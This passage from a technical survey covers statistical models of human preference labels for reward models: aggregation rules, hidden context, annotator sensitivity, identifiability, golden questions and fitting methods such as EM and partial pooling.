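Halpern and colleagues prove that the response with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, so the response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, which is its Borda score. The average predicted win rate rises with the reward, so the two rankings match.

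Suppose that 51% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 49% in the order B, C, A. A wins 51% of its votes. B wins 49% of its votes against A and all of its votes against C, an average of 74.5%, so the reward model ranks B first. Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training. A then wins both of its contests and ranks first. Ranking responses by the number of majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule.

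Borda scores favour widely acceptable responses over ones that divide opinion, which critics say rewards blandness. They also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters voted for C over B, B's average would fall to 49% and A would come first.

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users are well off and each lose 1 unit of benefit from the distraction, while the other 20% each gain 20 units, providing the information gives an average gain of 3.2 units but loses the vote by 80% to 20%. They prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes.

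Pooling can also produce cycles, which no reward model can fit. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each group is consistent, but two thirds of all annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. The three log-odds are each 0.69 and sum to 2.08, whereas score differences around a cycle always sum to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use these win rates in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that part of a reward model's loss can remain even when it can distinguish all the responses. The best it can do here is score them equally, which adds 0.057 to the average loss per vote. They separate this loss from the loss that occurs when a network can't distinguish the responses.

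### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects votes but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". It includes the annotator's identity and the instructions they followed. To detect it, their distributional preference learning gives each response a spread w as well as an average reward r:

P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(w_A² + w_B²))

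Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A lead of 1 gives 92% of the votes if both spreads are 0.5, but 64% if both are 2.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Differences between the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the team trained on only the helpfulness votes, and 77% on only the harmlessness votes. The figure fell to 53% on the combined data, without labels for the two aims, which showed that the method had detected the conflict between them.

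The spread also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. When each response was scored near the bottom of its predicted range, a high average was no longer enough for a response to win if some annotators considered it dangerous. This reduced the rate to 13% in one version of the method and 20% in another, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points.

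We can't tell from a wide spread alone what caused it, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random errors as hidden context too, so careless annotation and a conflict of values can both widen the spread. Modelling disagreement also doesn't guarantee that an AI system's answers will reflect it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can select one target from several acceptable answers.

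### Votes without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no preference to report. Treating disagreement as error and treating it as a difference in values both assume that they do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers can change almost at random when they are asked again. Some preferences form only when someone asks, and depend on the wording or what comes to mind. Annotators may also misread the task, or understand a word such as "helpful" differently.

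In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Of the 44 inconsistent cases with identical text, the team attributed 25 to having no real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to measurement problems and one to a real but unsettled view. These categories depend on the researchers' judgment of which exchanges a person could reasonably have a view on.

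They also argue that a richer noise model could not handle all this. They accept that a model can treat picking A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference for A. But a person with no view also casts scattered votes, and a model should learn nothing from those. They add that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

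Part of that link may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Each rating also covers a single item, so an annotator who is stricter on one day could give different ratings and still make the same comparisons. However, comparisons can change too, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left the "slightly better" votes out of its model tests because they changed so often on repetition.

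### Data that could tell the explanations apart

With one anonymous vote per person, an even split has at least three possible explanations. Everyone may be choosing at random, two camps may hold firm and opposite views, or people with no preference may be picking a side because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of such votes can distinguish them. Several annotators per item are not enough either. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, notes that a 2-1 split could mean only that one person misread the post.

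Asking people to vote again on the same pair separates firm views from random choice. If two different people disagree half the time but nobody changes their own vote, all of the disagreement is stable. If people also disagree with themselves half the time, none of it is stable. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between how often people disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves measures stable disagreement exactly, provided that each person's repeated votes are independent given their stable views. A "no preference" option shows how many people would rather not choose.

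Their tests used only simulated data. Estimating the gap to within 5 percentage points on a single evenly split pair would take about 400 people, each voting twice. Averaging over many pairs would require far fewer votes per pair and would still show which kinds of prompt produce stable disagreement.

Repeat votes cannot show whether a stable difference reflects values, expertise or a lasting misunderstanding. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will vote consistently. Comparing experts with other annotators can help. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The ranking of the six generators did not change, but Jha estimates an 86% probability that a ranking of ten would have changed.

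The 9.2% could arise by chance even if experts and crowdworkers want the same things. If all four annotators independently picked the more popular response 82% of the time, about 9% of such pairs would show opposite winners. The two experts also gave different verdicts on 50.1% of all pairs, counting ties as a separate verdict. Better evidence of a difference between the groups is that three language-model judges all agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha first attributed this gap to noisy labels but dropped the explanation because it predicted a larger gap for more consistent judges, and their gap was smaller.

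Many datasets do not allow even this comparison. PRISM has only one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 contains combined scores without annotator identities. Developers who want to study disagreement need to keep individual votes and have some annotators judge the same pairs. They could also test the role of knowledge by showing the two generalists the bug in answer B and asking them to vote again. If the generalists switch to A, they lacked information. If they still prefer B, they probably value something other than correctness.

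## The joint model and what the data can identify

Quality, prompts, annotators, covariates and tastes can all enter one formula. The log-odds that annotator k picks response A over response B on prompt x are

log-odds = a_x θ_k [(m_A − m_B) + (ρ_A − ρ_B)] + γ (c_A − c_B) + β t + u_k (v_A − v_B)

- m_A − m_B is the generator gap, the difference in mean quality between the two generators.
- ρ_A − ρ_B is the residual gap. Each ρ adds up the generator's fit to the prompt and the random variation of this one response (f_gx + e in the earlier notation).
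- a_x is the discrimination of the prompt and θ_k the sensitivity of the annotator. They multiply the whole quality gap.
- c_A − c_B is the difference in a covariate such as length, and γ is its effect.
- t is 1 when A is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and β is the position bias.
- v is the amount of some trait in a response, and u_k is how much more annotator k likes that trait than the other annotators do.

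The difficulty of the prompt is missing because it cancels.

For a prompt with a = 0.5, an annotator with θ = 1.5, a generator gap of 1.2 and a residual gap of −0.4, the first term is 0.5 × 1.5 × (1.2 − 0.4) = 0.6. If length adds 0.2, position adds 0.1 and the annotator's taste subtracts 0.5, the total is 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of picking A. Many other combinations of values give the same total.

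*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a closely related formula to language-model judges. Each pair has one shared preference, and each judge has a positive slope on it. Further terms cover a judge's tendency to favour the candidate labelled A and the shifts when the presentation changes. The shared preference is a single number per pair that combines a_x, the generator gap and the residual gap, so the model does not separate them.

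### The many-facet Rasch model

The classical relative of the joint model is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, developed for performances that several raters mark. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it for ratings of hateful comments on a ten-question survey. The log-odds of a rating of k rather than k − 1 are

log-odds = q − δ − α − τ_k

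where q is how hateful the comment is, δ the difficulty of the survey question, α the severity of the rater and τ_k the threshold for that step of the rating scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the same approach to people's ratings of AI outputs.

The many-facet Rasch model describes a rater mainly by severity, which is added to the other terms and so cancels when the rater compares two responses. Sensitivity does not cancel, but the model assumes it is the same for every rater. According to the *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), extended versions let severity drift and add response styles but still treat raters as equally consistent, and only the "generalized" versions let consistency vary between raters.

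Rasch researchers leave slopes out on purpose. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that these researchers treat a poor fit as information about the items or raters, not as a reason to change the model. Leaving slopes out also has a practical benefit, because a purely additive model leaves only additive constants undetermined, while the products in the joint model leave more undetermined.

### What the likelihood leaves free

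As in the Bradley-Terry model, the data don't determine the zero point, but requiring the generator means m to sum to zero fixes it. Setting one generator's mean to zero would also work, but Fang and colleagues cite a recommendation to use the sum constraint because it minimises the variance of the estimates. The residuals also need a constraint, because raising m_A by 1 and lowering ρ by 1 for all of A's responses leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The usual constraint is that residuals average zero for each generator and on each prompt. This makes m_A an average over the prompts in the dataset, so a generator that is good at coding gets a higher m from a dataset with more coding prompts.

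The votes determine only the product of quality, a and θ, so increasing the scale of one can be offset by decreasing the scale of another, as in the earlier example of the 60% win rate. Fixing the scales requires two conventions, such as setting the geometric mean of the a values and that of the θ values to 1. Xu and colleagues use the geometric mean for their judges, while Yu and colleagues set the arithmetic mean of the sensitivities to 1. Under either convention, θ measures an annotator's sensitivity relative to the panel. If every annotator became half as sensitive, the average θ would still be 1 and all the estimated quality gaps would halve. If all generators were equally good, θ would have no effect on the votes, so nobody could estimate it, as Xu and colleagues note.

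The data also don't determine the sign of the qualities. Reversing the signs of every quality and every θ leaves all the products unchanged, so a panel that recognises quality and a panel that always picks the worse response can produce the same votes. Xu and colleagues require every sensitivity to be positive. Yu and colleagues require only a positive average, which allows for a few annotators who vote in reverse. Both rules assume a mostly honest panel, which can't be tested from the votes, however many there are. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, Crowd-BT converged on the reversed ranking when this assumption was false.

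With two or more taste traits, the axes can be rotated without changing the predictions. Suppose the traits are brevity and formality, an annotator has a liking of 1 for each, and A is 2 units briefer than B but equally formal. Taste then adds 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2 to the log-odds. If we replace the traits with "brief and formal" and "brief but informal", each scaled by 1/√2, the annotator's likings become 1.41 and 0, the differences between the responses become 1.41 and 1.41, and the sum is still 2. Yu and colleagues fix the axes much as principal component analysis does. They require the traits to be uncorrelated across responses and have a standard scale, the annotators' likings for them to be uncorrelated, and the first trait to account for the most disagreement. Each trait can still change sign. Because other axes would give the same predictions, a label such as "brevity" is the analyst's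 interpretation of one choice of axes.

### Two blocks of prompts

Apart from the sign, the equivalent fits so far differ only in convention. A dataset's design can create more important ambiguities. Suppose team 1 labels one block of prompts and team 2 labels another. Generator A is 1 point better than generator B and wins 73% of the votes in both blocks. The table gives A's win rate under three explanations, including its win rate if the teams swapped blocks.

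| Explanation | Team 1, block 1 | Team 2, block 2 | Team 1, block 2 | Team 2, block 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 and θ = 1 everywhere | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Block 2 has a = 0.5, team 2 has θ = 2 | 73% | 73% | 62% | 88% |
| Each team is half as sensitive on the other's block | 73% | 73% | 62% | 62% |

The existing data fill only the first two columns, where the explanations agree. A developer would want to know which is right, because in the second explanation team 2 is twice as sensitive as team 1 and its prompts are half as informative. The scale conventions don't distinguish the explanations, because rescaling the second to geometric means of 1 gives values of 1.41 and 0.71 for a and 0.71 and 1.41 for θ, and their product is still 1 in both blocks.

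Having one team label both blocks removes part of the ambiguity. If team 1's sensitivity is already well known, 100 of its votes on block 2 have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is usually enough to tell 73% from 62%. But a result of 62% would fit both the second and third explanations. In the third, each team knows its own subject best, which no combination of one a per block and one θ per team can reproduce. Separating these two explanations also requires votes from team 2 on block 1.

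HelpSteer3-Preference has this kind of gap between its multilingual prompts and the rest, because a different contractor supplied the annotators for each.

### How the data must connect

The example generalises to a network in which a line joins an annotator to a prompt whenever that annotator labels a pair for that prompt. If the network falls into separate pieces, doubling every a and halving every θ within one piece changes no probability. Annotators and prompts must therefore form one connected network. A line helps only if the two responses differ in quality, because equal responses split the votes evenly at any slope.

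Comparisons must also link all the generators into one connected network. Otherwise, adding a constant to every score in a group that is disconnected from the rest leaves the fit unchanged. *Subset connectedness*, part of the manual for Linacre's Winsteps software, gives an example with students. Student 1 scores 0.09 and student 2 scores −2.25 in the same subset, so student 1 is 2.34 units more able. Student 11 scores −0.45 in a separate subset, so the 0.54 difference from student 1 is meaningless. The program still prints a full set of scores, but infinitely many other sets fit equally well.

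Each Arena visitor and the prompts they write form a separate piece of the network, so *am-ELO* cannot distinguish a visitor's θ from the typical discrimination of that visitor's prompts.

Both kinds of connection are necessary but not always sufficient. Suppose the same annotators compare A with B only on coding prompts and B with C only on essays. Both connections hold, but doubling the gap between A and B while halving *a* for coding prompts leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Different kinds of prompt must therefore share some pairs of generators. Xu and colleagues avoid such problems by assuming that every judge has some chance of comparing every pair. In Yu and colleagues' model, each judge has a separate set of scores, so each judge's comparisons must link all the generators.

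A score can be identifiable and still have an infinite estimate, for instance when a generator wins all its comparisons. Fang and colleagues cite a condition from 1957 for finite estimates in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. However the generators are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other.

### One vote per pair

Connected data can still leave a response's residual quality out of reach. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator picks A in a particular pair. It varies between pairs because the residuals do. If each pair gets one vote, the chance that the vote goes to A is the average of p, written E[p], and nothing else about p affects the data. If two annotators vote independently on each pair, both pick A with probability E[p²], which gives

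variance of p = P(both pick A) − P(one picks A)²

In the earlier example with a generator gap of 1, this variance raises the agreement rate between two annotators from 56% to about 68%.

Saravanan and colleagues use the same calculation to measure stable disagreement, but apply it to repeated votes by one person instead of votes on one pair.

In principle, the exact shape of the logistic curve can distinguish variation in responses from annotator noise. When the generator gap in that example rises from 1 to 2, A's win rate rises to 81.6% if the responses vary and to 81.2% if the annotators are noisy. Detecting this difference of 0.4 percentage points would take tens of thousands of votes, and a slightly different distribution of residuals could remove it.

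Different kinds of repeated votes isolate different terms in the model. Suppose A and B each win half the votes overall, two annotators agree on 65% of pairs, and an annotator who judges the same pair twice votes the same way 80% of the time. Chance alone would give 50% agreement. The first 15 points above chance come from what annotators share, including response quality and any common bias towards length. The next 15 come from stable individual differences, such as taste. In the remaining 20% of cases, annotators contradict their own first vote. Annotators who remember that vote will appear more consistent than they are, so the second vote should come after a delay.

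A free ρ for every response can also absorb the effect of that response's length, which the covariates are meant to capture. The usual solution is to assume that residuals are small unless the votes show otherwise, so that γ captures effects common to many responses. Position is easier to separate if annotators see pairs in random order, because the stronger response is then on the left only half the time.

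### When difficult prompts go to the best annotators

Companies often send their hardest comparisons to experts or to a stronger judge. This can hide how much better they are than other annotators. Suppose ordinary prompts have a = 1 and subtle ones a = 0.5, experts have θ = 2 and other annotators θ = 1, and the quality gap is always 1. If 80% of the experts' work is subtle but only 20% of the others' is, the experts pick the better response 76% of the time and the others 71%. An analyst who ignores the differences between prompts would estimate sensitivities of 1.16 and 0.89, so the experts would look 1.3 times as sensitive as the others when they are actually twice as sensitive. If half of each group's work were subtle, the estimated ratio would be 1.9.

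Routing can distort the generators' scores as well. If people rated responses singly, sending hard prompts to strong generators would lower those generators' average rating. Comparisons avoid this because difficulty cancels, but fit and discrimination can still bias the scores. Suppose A is 1 point better than B at coding and 1 point worse at fiction, so they are equal on an even mix. If 80% of their comparisons are on coding, A wins 64% of the votes and appears 0.57 points better. And if strong generators are mostly compared with each other on prompts with low discrimination, the gaps between them will look too small.

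Fang and colleagues note that the standard theory assumes comparisons are chosen independently of strength, and that relaxing this assumption means modelling the choice along with the results. The joint model can correct for routing by recorded features, such as prompt type, as long as some prompts of each type go to everyone, but it can't correct for a supervisor who passes on whatever looks confusing and keeps no record of it.

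### What each remedy buys

Four changes to the way developers collect labels address these problems.

- Random assignment makes groups alike on average. If chance had decided which prompts went into which block, the two blocks would have nearly the same average a, and the second explanation in the table would be unlikely even without overlap. Winsteps recommends a similar step for disconnected data in which chance decided who did which task. The analyst fixes the groups' average ability at the same value and attributes the remaining difference to the tasks. This settles averages, not the slope of any single prompt.
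- Overlap replaces that assumption with evidence, and a little can be enough. Linacre, in *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, describes a plan for marking essays with 96 ratings, 8% of the full design. Each essay gets one rating, and no judge rates the same examinee twice. The cost is low precision, and slopes need more data than the severities this plan was meant to estimate.
- Repeated labels separate the residual quality of responses, stable taste and random error. They use votes that could have gone to new pairs.
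- Questions with known answers fix the sign and measure annotators against the truth instead of against one another.

Reference items with many votes can also put new annotators on an existing scale. Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people, then estimated the severity of nine language models on that scale. This assumes that the human scale also fits the new annotators. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a separate scale to the language models' ratings of a larger set of comments, it ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. However, comments had to be much more extreme before the models endorsed the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

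### Golden questions

Golden questions are comparisons with known answers that a company mixes in with the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how to base annotators' pay on them. In one version of the model, an annotator's effort sets θ, the slope on the quality gap. The company can't observe effort, so it estimates θ from n golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

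As more golden questions make this test more accurate, annotators can save effort by staying only just above the pass mark, where the outcome is still uncertain. Liu and colleagues prove that, with the best possible contract, the variance of the outcome shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 100 to 400 questions therefore reduces the variance by a factor of only about 2.3. If effort were fixed, the variance would shrink exponentially with n.

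This analysis implies that golden questions should have nearly certain answers and should look like the other questions. A reward model can pick candidates by selecting the pairs on which its prediction is most confident, and experts can then check them. When the reward model was tested on the tenth of pairs it was most confident about, it matched more than 90% of the recorded labels on most of six preference datasets.

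Liu and colleagues tested the second rule with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits study participants. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were golden. The golden pairs looked like any others to half the participants, while the rest saw the same two pairs with an instruction to select a particular response. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base pay depended on an attention check.

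| Golden questions | Accuracy on other pairs, passed | Accuracy on other pairs, failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that disguised questions identify good annotators better, but the evidence is weak. With 45 people per condition and seven other pairs each, the 4-point advantage has a standard error of at least about 5 points.

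The rule about certainty also limits what golden questions can measure. The two in this experiment had predicted preferences above 99.99%, which corresponds to a quality gap of more than 9. An annotator with θ = 0.5 would get such a question right 99% of the time, while someone clicking at random would fail at least one of the two 75% of the time. These questions can therefore catch careless annotators but not undiscerning ones. Estimating θ would require pairs with smaller gaps, whose correct answers are harder to establish. The reward model's biases could also affect which questions it selects, so there is good reason to have experts check them.

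### What public datasets record

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) points out that every preference dataset contains at least a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. This minimum is enough to train a reward model but not to estimate any of the annotator terms, and some datasets record more.

| Dataset | What it records | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Six generators; separate votes from two crowdworkers and two experts per pair | Separating residual quality from annotator noise, and comparing the two groups |
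| Arena votes from 2023 | Both generators and an identifier for the voter; one vote per pair | Generator scores, and θ combined with the discrimination of the voter's prompts |
| PRISM | Generators and participants; one participant per conversation | Much the same as the Arena votes |
| UltraFeedback | Responses from many generators, with ratings by GPT-4 | Generator scores according to one judge |
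| HelpSteer2 | Combined scores without annotator identities | No estimates for individual annotators |

MultiPref is the most useful of these for the joint model, but its four votes per pair are too few to estimate much about any single pair. Repeat votes by the same person on the same pair are even rarer, and the near-repeats in PRISM arose only by chance.

The common two-response version of UltraFeedback also lacks the random error that θ is meant to capture. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the winner is the response GPT-4 rated highest and the loser is a random lower-rated one, so the label always agrees with the ratings.

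Shen and colleagues' results show how hard it is to interpret data with only the minimum. They trained reward models on four datasets after flipping some of the labels. As the share of flipped labels grew, predictions moved towards 50%, sooner for HH-RLHF than for some of the other datasets. They suggest that HH-RLHF may have had noisier labels to begin with. But they also found that the two responses in its pairs are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, so smaller quality gaps could also explain the result. Only further votes on the same pairs could show how much of it is due to noise.

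## Fitting the model when most annotators have few labels

Even a dataset with all the right connections can be hard to fit, because most annotators cast only a few votes. Arena's early data contained 33,000 votes from 13,000 IP addresses, about 2.5 per address. The 50-vote minimum in the *am-ELO* test kept only 4,321 of those votes (13%) and well under 1% of the voters, so the small gain from adding sensitivities applies only to Arena's heaviest users.

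### Why the starting point matters

Fitting the model means finding the parameter values that make the recorded votes most probable. This is easy for the plain Bradley-Terry model because the log-likelihood is concave once one score is fixed. An algorithm that keeps increasing it will therefore reach the same maximum from any starting point.

When the quality gap d is multiplied by a sensitivity θ, the log-likelihood is no longer concave. Suppose an annotator picks A over B in 73% of many votes. The values θ = 1 and d = 1 match this rate, with an average log-likelihood of −0.58 per vote, and θ = −1 and d = −1 fit equally well. At the midpoint, where both values are zero, the predicted win rate is 50% and the average log-likelihood falls to −0.69. A concave function can't be lower at the midpoint than at both ends, so the log-likelihood has at least two peaks with a dip between them.

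The dip is also a bad starting point, because a gradient search cannot move when every θ and d is zero. The derivative for a score is proportional to θ, and the derivative for θ is proportional to d. It is sensible to start with a θ of 1 for every annotator and scores from a plain Bradley-Terry fit. If most annotators are honest, this also starts the search on the slope that leads to the correct peak.

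### Three fitting methods

*Joint gradient ascent* updates all scores and sensitivities together in small steps along the gradient. After each of its 2,000 steps, *am-ELO* divides the sensitivities by their sum so they add up to 1. The rankings from five random starts agreed with this division, but without it, two starts gave one ranking and the other three gave its exact reverse. Dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign of every sensitivity, and later steps then reverse the order of the scores.

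Xu and colleagues avoid reversals by working with the logarithm of θ, which keeps θ positive. But the logarithm approaches minus infinity for a judge who is close to guessing, and they had to leave out one such judge because the fit became numerically unstable. Such a judge also changes the other estimates, because they fix the geometric mean of the sensitivities at 1. If one of 18 judges drops from a θ of 1 to 0.001, the other 17 must rise by an average factor of 1.5, and every quality gap shrinks to compensate.

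*Expectation-maximisation* (EM) alternates between estimating an unobserved quantity and updating the model's parameters. In the Dawid-Skene model, the unobserved quantity is the true answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies that model to preference labels with ties. EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it may stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest.

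Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, developed an EM algorithm for the sensitivity model. Here the unobserved quantity is a weight for each vote, which replaces the logistic curve with a parabola that is easy to maximise. Let d be the winner's score minus the loser's in each vote. One round then has four steps:

1. Compute each vote's expected weight, κ = tanh(θd/2) / (2θd), or 1/4 if θd is zero.
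2. Set each annotator's θ to Σd / (2Σκd²), summing over that annotator's votes.
3. Solve a set of linear equations for the scores, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until they settle.
4. Shift the scores to average zero, rescale them to a standard size and rescale the sensitivities to compensate.

Suppose an annotator picks the better response in 8 of 10 pairs, and every pair has a gap of 1. Then Σd is 8 − 2 = 6. If θ starts at 1, κ is 0.231 and the new θ is 6 / (2 × 0.231 × 10) = 1.30. If the scores stay fixed, the next round gives 1.36, and the estimates approach 1.39, the log-odds of 80%.

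With enough votes, step 3 comes close to the best solution for the current weights, but the full algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a point where the likelihood is flat. The proof also assumes that each vote is equally likely to come from any annotator, which is far from true in a crowd with a few heavy users. Step 4 doesn't determine the sign either. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes the same ambiguity in Jin and colleagues' model.

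*Alternating updates* suit models with taste traits, such as HJA. Yu and colleagues hold the generators' scores and traits fixed while they update the judges' sensitivities and tastes, then do the reverse. Each half is a concave problem, and a penalty discourages large changes.

After each round, the algorithm re-anchors the parameters, because the trait may have absorbed part of the consensus score. Suppose the trait v has become w + 0.3s, where w is unrelated to the consensus score s. For a judge with a taste u of 0.5, the algorithm moves 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 from the taste term to θ and keeps w as the trait. This doesn't change the predictions. In simulations without re-anchoring, the estimated scores were less accurate, but the rankings were often still good.

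HJA gets some of its starting values by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each judge's votes. This is reasonable for language models that have each cast a thousand votes, but impossible for an Arena visitor who has cast two.

### Partial pooling

When an annotator has only a few labels, the best-fitting θ can be far from the true value, whichever algorithm finds it. An ordinary annotator with θ = 1, judging pairs with a known gap of 1, picks the better response 73% of the time. If many such annotators judge five pairs each, 21% of them will get all five right by chance, and the best-fitting θ for a perfect record is infinite. Another 12% will get at most two right and receive a negative θ, as if they tended to prefer the worse response.

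Dropping these annotators wastes their votes, while giving everyone the same θ ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that shrinks each estimate towards the group mean, by more when the annotator's own votes say little. If sensitivities in the group have a standard deviation of τ, and an annotator's own estimate has a standard error of SE, the weight on that estimate is approximately

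weight = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

and the rest goes to the group mean.

Suppose the group mean is 1 and τ is 0.5. An annotator who picks the better response 60% of the time at a gap of 1 has a θ of 0.41 before pooling. The standard error is 0.91 with 5 votes and 0.09 with 500, so the weight rises from 23% to 97%. The table gives the exact pooled estimates, along with those for two other annotators who cast five votes.

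| Better response chosen | θ from own votes | θ after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | −0.41 | 0.67 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 1.27 |
| 300 of 500 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

This example took the group mean and spread τ as given. A Bayesian hierarchical model estimates them from all annotators, together with each annotator's sensitivity θ. It must average over the possible sensitivities when estimating τ. Maximising the joint probability density over all the parameters at once fails, because the density grows without limit as τ shrinks to zero and every θ moves to the mean.

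Many annotators with few votes each can reveal the spread even though no individual estimate is useful. In the example above, about 1,800 annotators with two votes each would be enough to distinguish a τ of 0.5 from zero, but no number of annotators would be enough if each had only one vote.

A simpler option is to choose the amount of shrinkage in advance. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on emotion, does this for each annotator's reliability with a prior distribution that favours fairly reliable but imperfect annotators. This prior keeps estimates based on few votes away from 0 and 1.

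MultiPref has more votes per annotator than Arena. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs received four votes from a pool of 227 annotators, or about 184 votes per annotator on average. Smaller samples of the data can still be sparse if comparisons are picked at random, which could leave an annotator with only one. *ResponseRank* therefore sampled annotators and kept all their comparisons.

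*RE-PO* (2025) estimated a reliability for each of the 227 annotators and found a highly reliable majority and a tail whose votes count for less. The tail remained under different priors, which is some evidence that it is real and not just the result of some annotators having few votes. This depends on how strong the priors were, because a strong prior would have pulled annotators with few votes back towards the majority.

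Some reliability scores are also biased against annotators with few votes. Huang and colleagues average an annotator's accuracy over three cases: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. Someone who has never voted for a tie gets zero for the third case, so their score can't exceed 0.67 even if they always recognise the better response. An annotator who calls 20% of pairs a tie has a 33% chance of casting no tie votes in five.

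A drawback of partial pooling is that a bot with five random votes will look almost like an ordinary annotator. Shrinking towards the mean of a more specific group can help, for example by using separate means for MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers. MultiPref also records how long each annotation took, which could help identify careless annotators before they have cast many votes.

### Predicting prompt parameters from text

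Prompts are even sparser than annotators, since a typical arena prompt gets one vote. Shrinking every prompt's discrimination towards the overall mean would make nearly all of them equal. The alternative is to predict the discrimination a_x from the text:

log a_x = w · φ(x)

φ(x) is a list of numbers describing the prompt, such as its topic and length or the output of a language model, and w contains weights shared by all prompts. The logarithm keeps a_x positive. If the weights give greetings a log a_x of −0.7, every greeting has a discrimination of about 0.5, including any with no votes.

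This works because votes on different greetings all help to estimate the same weights. With 2,000 votes on 2,000 different greetings, all at a gap of 1, the standard error of their typical slope is about 0.05, a tenth of the error from 20 votes on a single prompt. These votes don't show how much individual greetings differ. A model can add a separate deviation for each prompt and shrink it towards zero, so that prompts with many votes can depart from the prediction.

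Prompt-to-Leaderboard uses the same idea to predict generator scores, and reward models use it to score responses. The accuracy of predictions for unusual prompts still depends on whether the patterns captured by the shared weights hold for those prompts.

### Intervals for scores and sensitivities

The Fisher information measures how sharply the log-likelihood is expected to curve around its peak. A vote contributes d²p(1 − p) to the information about θ, where d is the quality gap between the two responses and p is the predicted probability. Votes on equally good responses therefore contribute nothing. If the gaps are known, the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If they are estimated, the calculation has to include all the parameters jointly, or the intervals will be too narrow.

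For the annotator who picked the better response 60% of the time, this gives a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.58 after 500 votes and −1.4 to 2.2 after five. With partial pooling, the interval after five votes is roughly 0 to 1.7, which is still too wide for any decision about that person.

Adding judge sensitivities moved GPT-4 into first place in Xu and colleagues' Arena ranking, but the intervals are too wide to support ranking it above Claude-v1. GPT-4 scored 0.728, with an interval of 0.515 to 0.941, and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, with an interval of 0.513 to 0.938.

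Xu and colleagues also report that the sensitivities made the intervals in this ranking 5.4% narrower on average, but the two sets of scores are on different scales. The highest and lowest scores were 1.31 apart with sensitivities and 1.93 apart without, so relative to that distance, the intervals with sensitivities were about 40% wider.

The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula for the standard error. The analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the recorded votes, with replacement, refits the model, and repeats this several hundred times. The spread of the estimates shows their uncertainty. Every refit must use the same sign convention, or reversed rankings will make the intervals far too wide.

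Resampling individual votes shows how the results might vary with the same annotators. To see how the results might vary with another group from the same population, the analyst can resample whole annotators, with all their votes. Neither method shows how uncertain the accuracy estimate is for an annotator who got five out of five, because every resample of those votes is also perfect.

### A fixed panel or a growing crowd

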